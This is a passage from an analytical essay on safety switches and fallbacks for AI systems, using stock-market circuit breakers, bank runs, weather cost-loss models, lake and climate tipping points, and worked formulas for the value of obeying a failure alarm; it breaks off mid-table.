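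This bargain can make Simplex switching possible again. The new limit requires the system to alternate between the two ends, and designers can record whose turn is next as part of the system's state. A controller can respect that limit forever. Neither group would call the result safe by its original standard, but both might accept it.

The bargain depends on what happens if talks fail. If the system would keep moving between 0 and 1, group A already has everything it wants and no reason to give any of it up, so Nash's rule leaves things as they are. Deciding what counts as "no deal" is another choice of baseline, and it can determine the outcome before anyone negotiates.

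The exam case is also a reason to be cautious about deliberation. When Ofqual consulted on its aims for the statistical method, 89 percent of respondents agreed with them, and Taylor adds that all the teaching unions supported the approach. That support did not last once individual results were published. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that tests of public acceptability had focused on how grades were calculated rather than on how the process would affect individuals. Taylor doubted that the policy could ever have succeeded. The Office agreed that winning public confidence was always going to be extremely difficult, but thought that more openness about the model's limits and more checking of individual results could have helped.

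People may judge a limit differently once they can see who falls on the wrong side of it. Ofqual could have shown a panel of students and parents some typical cases in the spring, including a strong student at a school with weak past results. If the panel had rejected the outcomes, Ofqual would still have had time to plan an alternative, such as the separate teacher certificate it had considered at the start.

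## What automatic halts in markets and banking show

Investors and bank depositors often react to a limit before it is reached, because they know what will happen then, whereas England's students could react to the algorithm only after it had set their grades. These early reactions can make a switch work much better or much worse than its designers calculated.

The circuit breaker, a rule that stops all trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too far, is the closest thing to a working Simplex switch in a social system. US exchanges introduced theirs in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the current rules, which the table matches to the parts of a Simplex design.

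| Part of a Simplex design | Counterpart in a US market-wide halt |
|---|---|
| Advanced controller | Continuous trading, much of it by computer programs |
| Observed state | The S&P 500 share index, recalculated every second |
| Switching condition | A fall of 7, 13 or 20 percent from the previous day's close |
| Backup | A 15-minute halt at 7 or 13 percent, or closure for the day at 20 percent |
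| Return rule | An auction in each stock sets a new price, and continuous trading resumes |

The table has no row for the constraint set, because a halt should protect trading itself rather than prevent a fall in prices. Staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, wrote in 1998 that exchanges should reserve halts for falls so abrupt that buyers might run out and markets might close one by one without a plan. The index is a proxy for the market's ability to keep matching buyers with sellers, which is harder to measure.

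Nobody has proved that the backup is safe, either. A halt guarantees that no shares trade at a lower price for 15 minutes, but prices can still fall afterward because people who wanted to sell still want to. Stopping trading also has consequences of its own, as stopping a vaccination programme does. Instead of a proof, the exchanges rely on tests of the halts and reopenings, which the industry runs four times a year. Knight Capital didn't take this precaution with its old code.

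### Five seconds in May 2010

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because its lowest threshold was then 10 percent, and the rules did not allow a halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. anyway.

A smaller switch did act in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 where much of the selling took place. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 contracts in those 13 minutes. Duffy (2010), then chairman of the exchange's owner, CME Group, told a US Senate committee that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second just before 2:45:28, and that the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds.

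Many investors leave stop orders, which become orders to sell once the price falls to a set level, and each of those sales can set off the next. The software makes a limited prediction, pausing trading when such a chain would carry the price beyond a fixed range. After the pause, trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the contract had risen almost 4 percent, to 1,097.

The SEC and the futures regulator concluded in their joint report, reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), that a pause can give traders time to reconsider and let programs reset. The sequence fits that explanation, since the recovery began while the fund manager's program was still selling, which it continued to do until 2:51. But this is one event, and there is no similar crash without a pause to compare it to. The pause also covered only the futures. At about that time, a second crisis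 was beginning in individual shares, some of which traded at one cent.

### Two bad days in China

China introduced its own circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 percent in the early afternoon. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that the fall reached 7 percent seven minutes after trading resumed.

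On January 7 the whole session lasted about half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. Liu (2023) says trading resumed at 9:57 a.m. and closed for the day three minutes later, while DW reports that the index's loss reached 7 percent one minute after trading resumed. By then, shares in Shanghai had lost 12 percent since December 31, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

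The Chinese regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump but conceded that it did more harm than good (Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a later evaluation by Wang, Kim and colleagues, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

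The United States had dropped a design close to China's 5 and 7 percent thresholds 18 years earlier. On October 27, 1997, US exchanges halted trading at 2:36 p.m. with the Dow down 4.5 percent. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the index was down about 7 percent, which closed the market for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group, the consensus afterward was that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of a closure may have added to the selling. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent the next year.

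The 1997 thresholds had also tightened without anyone deciding to tighten them, because the exchanges had set them in points and the market had risen. A fall of 350 points was about 5.4 percent of the Dow when the exchanges proposed that threshold, but only 4.5 percent by October.

### March 2020 and Korea's record year

US exchanges did not halt the whole market again until March 2020, when fear of the pandemic led to four halts in ten days.

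| Date in 2020 | Time the S&P 500 was down 7% | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and second-to-second price movements settled down. The working group concludes that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, so they were judging their own rule. They also could not observe the same four days without halts. Hui Chen, a professor of finance, says in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as it neared the threshold and would probably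 have been fine without the halts.

A monitor can be too late no matter how often it checks. On March 16, bad news had built up since Friday, so the index was down 7 percent one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had traded.

Most of the recent cases come from South Korea. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) gives the rule for the country's main index, the KOSPI. A fall of 8 percent that lasts more than a minute, or a fall of 15 percent, stops trading for 20 minutes, and a 10-minute auction follows. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026) reports that the exchange had halted KOSPI trading eleven times by late June 2026, five of them that year. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counts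 the halt of November 6 as the exchange's tenth of the year.

The KOSPI kept falling after one halt and partly recovered after another within a week. The Korea Times' *KRX activates circuit breaker on KOSPI, KOSDAQ, halting trade for 20 minutes* (2026) reports that the index was down 8.1 percent at 11:20 a.m. on March 4, and MoneyWeek's *Stock market circuit breaker* (2026) puts the day's fall at 12 percent. On March 9, the exchange halted trading at about 10:31 a.m., and by 2:30 p.m. the loss had shrunk to 6.5 percent, according to The Financial News (2026). Neither outcome shows the effect of the halt itself, because the news that moved prices kept coming during the halts.

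Korea also has a milder switch, the "sidecar", which is closer to what Simplex designers would want for an AI system. It suspends only program trading, in which computers place large batches of orders, while other investors can keep trading. The exchange used it for the second session in a row on November 23, 2026, suspending program trading for five minutes after index futures had fallen at least 5 percent (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026).

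### How a halt can cause the fall it guards against

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in theory that traders who expect a halt may trade earlier, which can make prices swing more. The 2017 draft by Chen and colleagues explains why, using a model with two kinds of investor. Optimists, who are right about the company's prospects, borrow money from pessimists to buy extra shares.

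1. While the market is open, the optimists can sell shares as prices fall and keep their debts under control. The share price is an average of what the two groups believe, weighted by their wealth.
2. During a closure, nobody can sell. Bad news could then leave the optimists owing more than their shares are worth, so they refuse to hold any shares on borrowed money when the market closes.
3. Somebody must still own every share at that moment. The price therefore has to fall all the way to what the pessimists think is fair, however little of the total wealth they have.
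4. The optimists foresee this low price and begin to sell before the index reaches the threshold.
5. Each piece of bad news now moves the price further than it would without the rule, which makes the index more likely to reach the threshold.

Traders call this pull the magnet effect. In the draft's main example, the optimists start the day with 90 percent of the wealth, and a 5 percent fall closes the market until evening. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold is about 6 percent, almost twice what it would be without the rule. Three-quarters of the way through, it is 4.5 percent, since a late closure locks investors in for less time. But the rule also makes daily price ranges above 6.5 percent less common and ranges between 4.5 and 6.5 percent more common, so a regulator concerned only with extremes might still want it.

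A halt triggered by an index can also spread a fall from some shares to others. When a few large companies drop, every share comes closer to being halted, which gives investors in healthy companies a reason to sell too. Liu found signs of this in Chinese trading from January 4, 2016. In the minutes after the market reopened, one group of shares tended to fall about three seconds after another.

### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

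In the published version of their paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) tested the theory on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market moved closer to the next threshold, prices became more volatile, sharp drops became more likely and trading grew heavier. Vereckey adds that the rise in volatility accelerated near the threshold. These results agree with the model. But the S&P 500 comes near a 7 percent fall only on very bad days, when markets without a halt rule are volatile too, so the effect of the rule is hard to isolate.

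Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts. This is direct evidence against a panic at the threshold, but it comes from only four halts, one of which began a second after the market opened.

The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect, reasoning that the index kept falling after the 7 percent halts and never reached 13 percent. The continued fall is weak evidence, because the theory predicts a rush to sell before a halt and is consistent with further selling afterward. The failure to reach 13 percent is better evidence, because on March 16 the index came within a percentage point of that threshold and turned back.

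The difference between China and the United States may arise because investors in China stood to lose more by waiting. When China's market reopened on January 7, a further fall of two percentage points would close it for about three and a half hours of trading. In the United States the next threshold was six points away, and reaching it would have halted trading for 15 minutes. The model predicts a much stronger pull in China, and the index there reached the next threshold both times. Two days are too few to prove this, but they suggest that regulators can weaken the effect by setting thresholds further apart and making closures shorter.

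### When the promise of a halt prevents one

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a rapidly falling market to a bank run, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. In banking, expecting a halt can help, as Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), whose model of a run became the standard one.

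Suppose 100 people each deposit $100 and the bank lends it all out. Each $100 lent returns $115 after a year, but only $100 if the bank calls the loan in early. The bank promises $110 to anyone who withdraws early, and 20 depositors will need to. Paying them takes $2,200. The other $7,800 grows to $8,970, or about $112 for each of the 80 who wait, which is more than the $110 they would get by withdrawing early.

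If everyone withdraws early, the bank owes $11,000 and can raise only $10,000. It pays 90 people in full, gives the next one $100 and has nothing for the last nine. Anyone who expects a run is therefore better off joining it, even though the bank was sound before the run.

Now suppose the bank announces in advance that it will stop paying after 20 early withdrawals. People who can wait know that they will get about $112 whatever the others do, so they have no reason to hurry. Only the 20 who need cash withdraw early, and the bank never has to suspend payments. In Simplex terms, the announcement has enlarged the recoverable set, because the bank can now survive a rumor that would otherwise have ruined it, even though its loans are the same as before.

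This works because the bank knows how many people will need cash. With these figures, depositors who can wait do better by waiting only if the bank stops at 30 withdrawals or fewer. If 40 people might need money, a limit of 30 could leave ten of them without it. A limit of 40 would pay them all but could leave those who waited with about $107, less than the $110 they could get by withdrawing early. Diamond and Dybvig prove that when demand is uncertain, no such contract can give depositors the best possible outcome. Government deposit insurance can, because the government can see how many people withdraw before it sets the tax that funds the insurance.

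The US bank holiday of 1933 involved both kinds of reaction. On February 14, the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks for eight days. Depositors in other states thought their own banks might close next, so they withdrew cash while they could, much as traders sell before a halt. By March 4, when Franklin Roosevelt became president, nearly every state had closed its banks or limited withdrawals.

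Roosevelt closed all the country's banks from March 6. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on March 9, and on March 12 Roosevelt said on the radio that the government would let only sound banks reopen. The first banks reopened the next day. In *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009), the economist William Silber reports that people brought back more than half of their hoarded cash within two weeks. Silber gives most of the credit to the act, which in effect insured all deposits in reopened banks by letting the Federal Reserve supply those banks with as much currency as they needed.

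Roosevelt's holiday suggests why the state closures spread the panic and the national one stopped it. The national closure left no open bank to run on, and depositors had good reason to believe that the banks would pay when they reopened. The holiday doesn't test Diamond and Dybvig's promise, though, since nobody had announced it as a rule before the run began.

### Finding the set and the rule together

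Robert Lucas made the general point about such reactions in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists of the time used estimates of how people had behaved under one policy to predict the effects of another. Lucas objected that people base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the behaviour that the estimates describe. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for circuit breakers. Price records from before a halt rule understate how often the rule will stop trading, so regulators who rely on them may set the threshold too tight.

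Designers make this mistake if they compute a recoverable set first and add the switch afterward. Suppose a fund holds $100 million in cash to cover withdrawals. It can suspend withdrawals and later reopen safely if at least $30 million is left. A suspension takes a day to arrange, and clients withdraw up to $10 million on an ordinary day, so the designers decide to suspend when cash falls to $40 million.

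Then they publish the rule. Clients who see the limit approaching rush to withdraw their money, and on the last day they take out a quarter of the remaining cash on top of the usual $10 million. The fund starts that day with $40 million and ends it with $20 million, which is too little to reopen.

It looks as if a limit of $50 million would solve this, since clients withdrew $20 million on the last day. But a quarter of $50 million is more than a quarter of $40 million, and the fund would end the day with $27.5 million. The designers need a limit s, in millions of dollars, that still works when clients know it. If a is the share of the remaining cash that clients withdraw because of the rule, then

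s − 10 − as ≥ 30, or s ≥ 40/(1 − a)

| Share withdrawn because of the rule | Lowest limit that works |
|---|---|
| None | $40 million |
| One quarter | $53.3 million |
| One half | $80 million |
| Three quarters | None, since $160 million is more than the fund has |

If clients react weakly to the rule, a workable limit exists, but the fund has to suspend sooner. No limit works if they react strongly, even though the fund looked recoverable before the rule was announced. The announcement has the opposite effect at Diamond and Dybvig's bank, where it prevents withdrawals that would otherwise have happened. A recoverable set computed without the switching rule can therefore be too large or too small.

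A verifier has to find a set and a rule that still satisfy the Simplex proof once people know the rule. If designers can show that the rule will never cause clients to withdraw more than half of the remaining cash, a limit of $80 million also covers every weaker reaction. This extends the cautious modelling that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for to the way people respond to the switch itself.

Keeping the limit secret wouldn't solve the problem, because people would guess at it until the first suspension revealed it. Depositors emptied banks outside Michigan without a published threshold to go by.

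A bound on people's reactions is easiest to defend when halts are short, such as a five-second trading pause, because people then gain little by acting before one. Basing the switch on one number that everybody can see also helps, because designers can then study how behaviour changes as that number nears the threshold. The number still has to track the harm, and Chen advises regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading as well as falling prices.

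Whoever operates the switch also needs the legal power to stop everything connected to it. In March 2020, CME staff manually halted the related futures about a minute after each stock market halt, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. In 1933, Roosevelt closed the banks under a 1917 wartime law, and Congress had to confirm that power three days later. Finally, people must know how the system will reopen. Exchanges reopen with an auction under published rules, but the government had to work out the terms for reopening the banks while they were shut.

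A stock exchange can meet all these conditions, but a benefits office that switches off its AI system would struggle with the first. The office in the earlier example provisionally pays the claims its staff can't decide, and it has set aside enough money for 12 weeks while it trains more people. Once the rule is public, some people without a valid claim may apply because they expect to be paid. If 400 of them apply each week and staff still decide 300 claims, the office adds about 393 ineligible claimants a week instead of 70, and the money runs out in the fifth week.

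## What detection is worth when the fallback is poor

If the benefits office learns within a day that its AI system has failed, but its fallback runs out of money in the fifth week, the office may still be unable to help most of the people affected. Information has value in a decision only if it can lead somebody to choose a better action than they otherwise would, so the value of an alarm depends on what people can do once it sounds.

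### The value of obeying an alarm

Suppose a monitor watches for failures of the world model that a safety proof relies on. The table lists the quantities that determine what the monitor is worth, with values for two invented cases.

| Symbol | Meaning | Simplex-like case | Social case |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| q | Chance that the alarm sounds if the model has failed | 0.95 | 0.95 |
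| f | Chance that the alarm sounds although the model is sound | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| L | Loss if the model fails and nobody switches | 100 | 100 |
| a | Avertable share, the part of the loss that switching can still prevent | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | Cost of switching to the fallback | 2 | 20 |

Switching whenever the alarm sounds and never switching lead to different results only if the alarm sounds. With probability pq the alarm is true, and switching prevents a loss of aL at a cost of C. With probability (1 − p)f it is false, and switching costs C for nothing. The value of always obeying the alarm is therefore

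V = pq(aL − C) − (1 − p)fC

The average gain from obeying the alarm is 0.095 × 98 − 0.045 × 2 = 9.22 in the Simplex-like case and 0.095 × 10 − 0.045 × 20 = 0.05 in the social case. The two monitors are equally accurate, but the poor fallback removes almost all the value of the second one. If the avertable share is only 0.2, true alarms gain nothing because switching causes as much loss as it prevents. False alarms still cause losses, so obeying the alarm loses 0.9 on average.

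Setting V to zero gives the avertable share at which obeying breaks even:

a* = (C/L) × (1 + (1 − p)f/(pq))

In the social case this is 0.2 × 1.474, or about 0.295. If the avertable share is lower, staff should ignore the alarm, which then has no value but does no harm. Staff can't ignore a Simplex monitor, because it switches automatically. With an avertable share of 0.2, an automatic switch would be worse than no monitor.

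The break-even share also depends on p, how often the model fails. If p is 0.02 instead of 0.1, most alarms are false and the break-even share rises to about 0.72. If p is 0.5, it falls to about 0.21. Hardly anyone could estimate p reliably for a model of a society, so officials may not know whether their fallback is good enough to justify acting on the alarm.

### Weather warnings

Users of weather forecasts make a similar calculation with the cost-loss model. Suppose a farmer can cover a crop for €200 and would lose €1,000 to frost without the cover. Covering the crop saves money on average if the chance of frost is above the cost divided by the loss (C/L), which here is 20 percent.

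The cost-loss model assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If the cover saves only 30 percent of the crop, the farmer spends €200 to save €300, so using it is worthwhile only if the chance of frost exceeds 67 percent. In general, the threshold becomes C/(aL), where a is the fraction of the loss that the precaution prevents.

In the social case, an alarm raises the chance that the model has failed from 10 percent to 68 percent (0.095/0.14). The threshold for switching is 20/30, or 67 percent, so the alarm only just justifies it. An official who forgot about the avertable share would use a threshold of 20 percent and switch with much weaker evidence. If the avertable share is 0.2, the threshold is 100 percent, so the official has no reason to switch even when certain that the model has failed.

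In the Simplex-like case, the threshold for switching is 2 percent, which is below the 10 percent chance of failure before any alarm. If running on the backup the whole time meant a loss of only 2, engineers should switch at once, for an average gain of 8, and the alarm would add only 1.22. In practice, running on a less capable backup all the time usually loses much more than a brief intervention does, so engineers wait for the alarm.

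### How delay uses up the avertable share

The longer a failure goes unnoticed, the less of the loss anyone can still prevent. Suppose the preventable share halves with every ten weeks that detection is delayed, and everything else stays the same.

| Fallback | Avertable share without delay | Break-even share | Latest alarm worth obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and cheap (C = 2) | 1 | 0.03 | 51 weeks |
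| Strong but expensive (C = 20) | 1 | 0.295 | 18 weeks |
| Weak and expensive (C = 20) | 0.3 | 0.295 | 2 days |

With the weak fallback, the alarm has to sound almost immediately, even though the harm develops as slowly as in the other two rows. A faster alarm uses fewer observations, so it tends to miss more failures or raise more false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) examines this limit for systems that nobody can model in detail.

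### Waiting for more evidence

When an alarm sounds, staff can wait for more evidence before deciding, and economists have a theory of when waiting is worthwhile. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed it in 1974 for irreversible decisions.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Suppose the land is worth 100 as a farm. As a forest, it is equally likely to be worth 160 or 20, so 90 on average. An owner who has to decide today should clear it. An owner who can learn the forest's value by waiting a year will keep it if it is worth 160 and clear it otherwise, which gives 130 on average. If waiting costs 10 in lost harvests, the owner still gains 20 over clearing it today. The OECD calls this gain from waiting quasi-option value.

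Waiting gains nothing if the owner learns nothing during the year, or would do the same thing anyway. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that in an all-or-nothing choice like this one, the option value can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole.

In the forest example, waiting keeps both choices open, because the owner can still clear the land later. People responding to an alarm about an AI system seldom have an option like that. The system may do permanent harm if they wait, but switching may require them to cancel contracts and hire staff, at a cost they can't recover if the alarm turns out to be false. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998) describes the same conflict in pollution control, where spending on cleaner equipment is a reason to wait and lasting damage is a reason to act early.

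Suppose the alarm in the social case has just sounded, and staff can either switch now or wait a month for a check that will settle whether the model has failed. Let r be the chance that it has failed, and a′ the avertable share after the month. Waiting is better if

(1 − r)C > r(a − a′)L

provided that switching would still be worthwhile after the month. The left side is the expected cost of switching for nothing, and the right side is the expected extra loss from the delay. With r at 68 percent, the left side is about 6.4, so staff should wait if the month reduces the avertable share by less than about 9.5 percentage points. If the share falls from 0.3 to 0.25, waiting is worth 3.4 on average and switching now only 0.36. If it falls to 0.2, waiting is worth nothing and staff should switch now. In the Simplex-like case, waiting pays only if it costs less than one percentage point, so the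 backup should nearly always act at once.

If staff could recover the losses from a mistaken switch, the left side would be zero and they should act immediately. If the harm did not grow while they waited, the right side would be zero and they should wait. When the losses from switching and the harm from waiting are both permanent, irreversibility alone doesn't favor either choice.

Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) studies this tension in climate policy. Cutting emissions now could avoid lasting damage, but it could also mean spending money on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. According to Pindyck's summary of Kolstad's result, when part of a policy's cost can't be recovered, greater uncertainty can justify either more or less pollution at the start.

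In Pindyck's own models, more uncertainty always means more delay. In one example, a $4 billion policy would end emissions of a pollutant that never breaks down. The policy becomes worthwhile when 6.7 million tons have built up, but if random changes in the amount of pollution are four times as large, the government should wait until there are 16.2 million tons. This happens because adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost, whereas waiting a little longer adds only a little pollution. Pindyck concedes that it may be extreme to assume that none of the cost is recoverable.

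The result therefore applies better to dismantling an AI system permanently than to pausing it for a week. Sims, an economist, notes that the unrecoverable cost of a policy often affects its timing more than the irreversible damage does, but wants to check whether this still holds when the damage includes an avoidable tipping point.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) applies similar reasoning to the spread of AI. In this model, harm can be discovered only through use, so wider adoption reveals it sooner. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also damage of 4 in each if AI proves harmful. Suppose also that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. If society could learn nothing from the first period, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 25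 percent.

When society can learn whether AI is harmful by adopting it, the best choice depends on whether society can give AI up again. If it can, immediate full adoption is best when the chance of harm is below about 39 percent, because finding out is worth the risk of one bad period. If it can't, immediate full adoption is best only when the chance is below about 15 percent. The 39 percent figure corrects a sign error in the formula printed in the draft.

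Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. Gans reaches a different conclusion, which he attributes partly to the models' assumptions about learning. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, knowledge comes with time whether or not anyone uses the technology, so early adoption has less benefit. In both accounts, a poor fallback is a reason to expand slowly.

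### Fast and slow responses to a failing lake

Some lakes can change abruptly from one lasting state to another, and statistical signs such as larger fluctuations may appear beforehand. Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock (2009) examined whether managers who saw such signs would still have time to prevent the change. *Turning back from the brink* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2010) summarises their study.

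They used a computer model of a lake with a large predatory fish and a smaller fish that eats plankton and the predator's young. The lake can settle into a state dominated by either species. People can push it toward the smaller fish by catching too many predators or by removing the fallen shoreline trees where young predators hide.

The remedies for the two causes work at very different speeds. Managers can cut fishing at once, and according to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), this could still prevent a permanent change ten years after the lake began to shift. Restoring the shoreline takes decades, and managers had to begin at least 45 years before the shift started.

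The warning signs grew strongly only once the shift was under way. This was early enough for managers who could cut fishing, but decades too late for those who had to restore the shoreline. At that point, the avertable share in the formula was still high in the first case and almost zero in the second. Restoring the shoreline could not have saved the lake even if a monitor had detected the shift on the day it began.

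Biggs and colleagues recommend setting a critical level for each warning sign at which managers must act, instead of waiting for the sign to change sharply. They also want governments to be able to respond faster, because better warning signs alone are not enough.

Reliable signs are hard to find in any case. Contamin and Ellison (2009) tested six indicators on another lake model and found that one based on rapid fluctuations gave the best advance warning, even when managers knew little about the causes of the shift. A later paper, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, reports less encouraging results from real lakes.

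### Crossing a threshold and coming back

An alarm that sounds after a system crosses a threshold can still be useful if the system changes slowly. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, using simple models of four parts of the climate. They define a threshold as the level of warming above which a part of the climate will eventually change state if the warming persists.

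In their model of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, the threshold is 4°C of warming. When warming peaked 1°C above the threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, the circulation collapsed and did not recover. When it peaked 2°C above the threshold but settled within 1,150 years, the circulation weakened and then recovered. The larger overshoot did less lasting damage because it was shorter.

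Ritchie and colleagues use a rule for how far and how long a system can exceed its threshold without changing state:

χ < 16τ²/tₑ²

Here χ is the size of the overshoot divided by the distance between the threshold and the level at which the system settles, tₑ is the time spent above the threshold, and τ is the time the system takes to recover from a small disturbance. If the time above the threshold doubles, the largest safe overshoot falls to a quarter.

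Under the rule, a system that recovers from small disturbances in a month and exceeds its threshold by a quarter of that distance has up to eight months to get back. With the same overshoot, a system that recovers in a day has up to eight days. In the climate models, melting ice and the ocean circulation allow overshoots lasting centuries, while the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon allow only decades or years.

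Neither the lake study nor the climate study included people who respond to the warning, so their numbers don't apply to societies. The comparison between fast and slow responses still applies, because any fallback has to take effect before the harm becomes permanent. Disconnecting a faulty trading program works within minutes, so it resembles cutting fishing, while rebuilding a team of trained clerks is slow and closer to restoring a shoreline.

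The overshoot rule is harder to apply to social systems. Ritchie and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier work, and most of their models have a single timescale. Nobody has measured τ for trust in a bank or for doctors' skills. A bank also loses deposits faster once people learn it is in trouble, so the time left to act may shrink as soon as the alarm becomes public. People also suffer during a social overshoot, and compensation may not make up for it.

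*The importance of transient social dynamics for restoring ecosystems* (2020) comes closer to a society by adding people's behaviour to a lake model. A lake that passed its threshold could still recover, but slow policy decisions and implementation strongly affected how long that took. People can also treat such findings as a reason to put off acting. Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) quotes Lade, a scientist who worried that readers of the overshoot study might conclude that climate action could wait a century.

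### What an alarm is good for without a safe fallback

Switching the AI system off is one possible response to an alarm. With the accuracy assumed above, a response is worth making if it prevents at least 1.47 times as much harm as it causes. Several modest responses can meet that test when shutdown does not.

The simplest fallback is to stop expanding the system. Suppose this prevents only 10 percent of the loss but causes a loss of 1, compared with 20 for switching the system off. The formula gives 0.095 × 9 − 0.045 × 1 = 0.81, far more than the 0.05 from switching it off. The alarm has to come before the expansion is finished, which is more likely if the operator released the system in stages.

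An alarm also gets people compensated sooner. Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses 50 new claimants a week, each of whom should receive €200 a week from then on. If the office discovers this after 10 weeks, it owes 2,750 missed payments, or €550,000. After 20 weeks it owes €2.1 million, almost four times as much, because more people have gone without money and for longer. Back pay doesn't return a home to someone who has been evicted, so early payment is worth more than the same sum later. The office also needs records of who was refused and when, and it has to start keeping them before anything goes wrong.

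Detection can show who is responsible for the harm, which may make companies more careful in future. In a separate working paper, Gans finds that in many scenarios, holding companies liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them beforehand.

But liability can also discourage companies from looking for harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that can investigate its product before release and a regulator that can act only afterward. If the regulator has proof of harm, it can ban the product or allow it in return for a fine. The fine may represent a partial remedy, such as a warning label or a limit on use.

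They show that rules which lead the regulator to make efficient decisions leave the company no reason to investigate. If the expected harm is moderate, the product stays on the market while nobody knows how harmful it is, so proof of harm only brings a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless the company shows how harmful it is, and if the company does, the fine takes all the profit. Lawmakers could encourage companies to investigate, for instance by limiting fines for the most dangerous products, but they would have to accept some worse decisions by the regulator. The same conflict could arise with alarms. A company that pays for every failure its own monitor detects has a reason to make the monitor less sensitive, so it may be better for someone else to run it.

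Correcting the world model can be worth more than any of these responses if many places use the same model. Suppose ten cities would each lose 10, and the model fails in one of them first. Even if nobody can help that city, the other nine can correct the model before it fails them too, which makes the avertable share 0.9. If the correction costs 20 in total, the alarm is worth 5.75. This assumes the cities are similar enough for the same correction to work in all of them, which Rittel and Webber would doubt.

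If the monitor raises no alarm, the chance that the model has failed drops from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent, so officials might be able to relax other costly checks.

Finally, people can use an early alarm to prepare a better fallback. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI. In its model, a pilot project is worth its cost only because it changes what the company can do when it later decides whether to adopt the system. The same reasoning applies to practising a fallback. If a hospital holds trial days without AI and finds that its doctors detect fewer growths, it gains from knowing this only if it then retrains them or changes its plans.

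### Faster alarms or better fallbacks

The formula makes it possible to compare improvements. The table starts from the social case and changes one or two numbers at a time.

| Improvement | Value of obeying the alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| The monitor catches every failure | 0.10 |
| The monitor raises no false alarms | 0.95 |
| The monitor makes no errors at all | 1.00 |
| The fallback costs 10 instead of 20 | 1.45 |
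| The fallback prevents 50 percent of the loss instead of 30 | 1.95 |
| The fallback costs 10 and prevents 50 percent | 3.35 |

Catching more failures is worth very little because the fallback prevents so little of the loss in each one. Reducing false alarms is worth more, since each one causes a loss of 20, but the total gain from accuracy can't exceed 0.95. Improving the fallback can gain more than that, and it also makes accuracy more valuable. If the fallback prevents 50 percent of the loss, catching every failure adds 0.15 instead of 0.05.

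The table leaves out speed. A faster alarm increases the avertable share, but that share also depends on how long people take to put the fallback into effect. Suppose a fallback could prevent 90 percent of the loss if it took effect immediately, and this share halves every 10 weeks. The monitor takes 2 weeks to detect a failure, and the organisation then needs 20 weeks to train staff.

| Detection delay | Time to start the fallback | Avertable share | Value of obeying the alarm |
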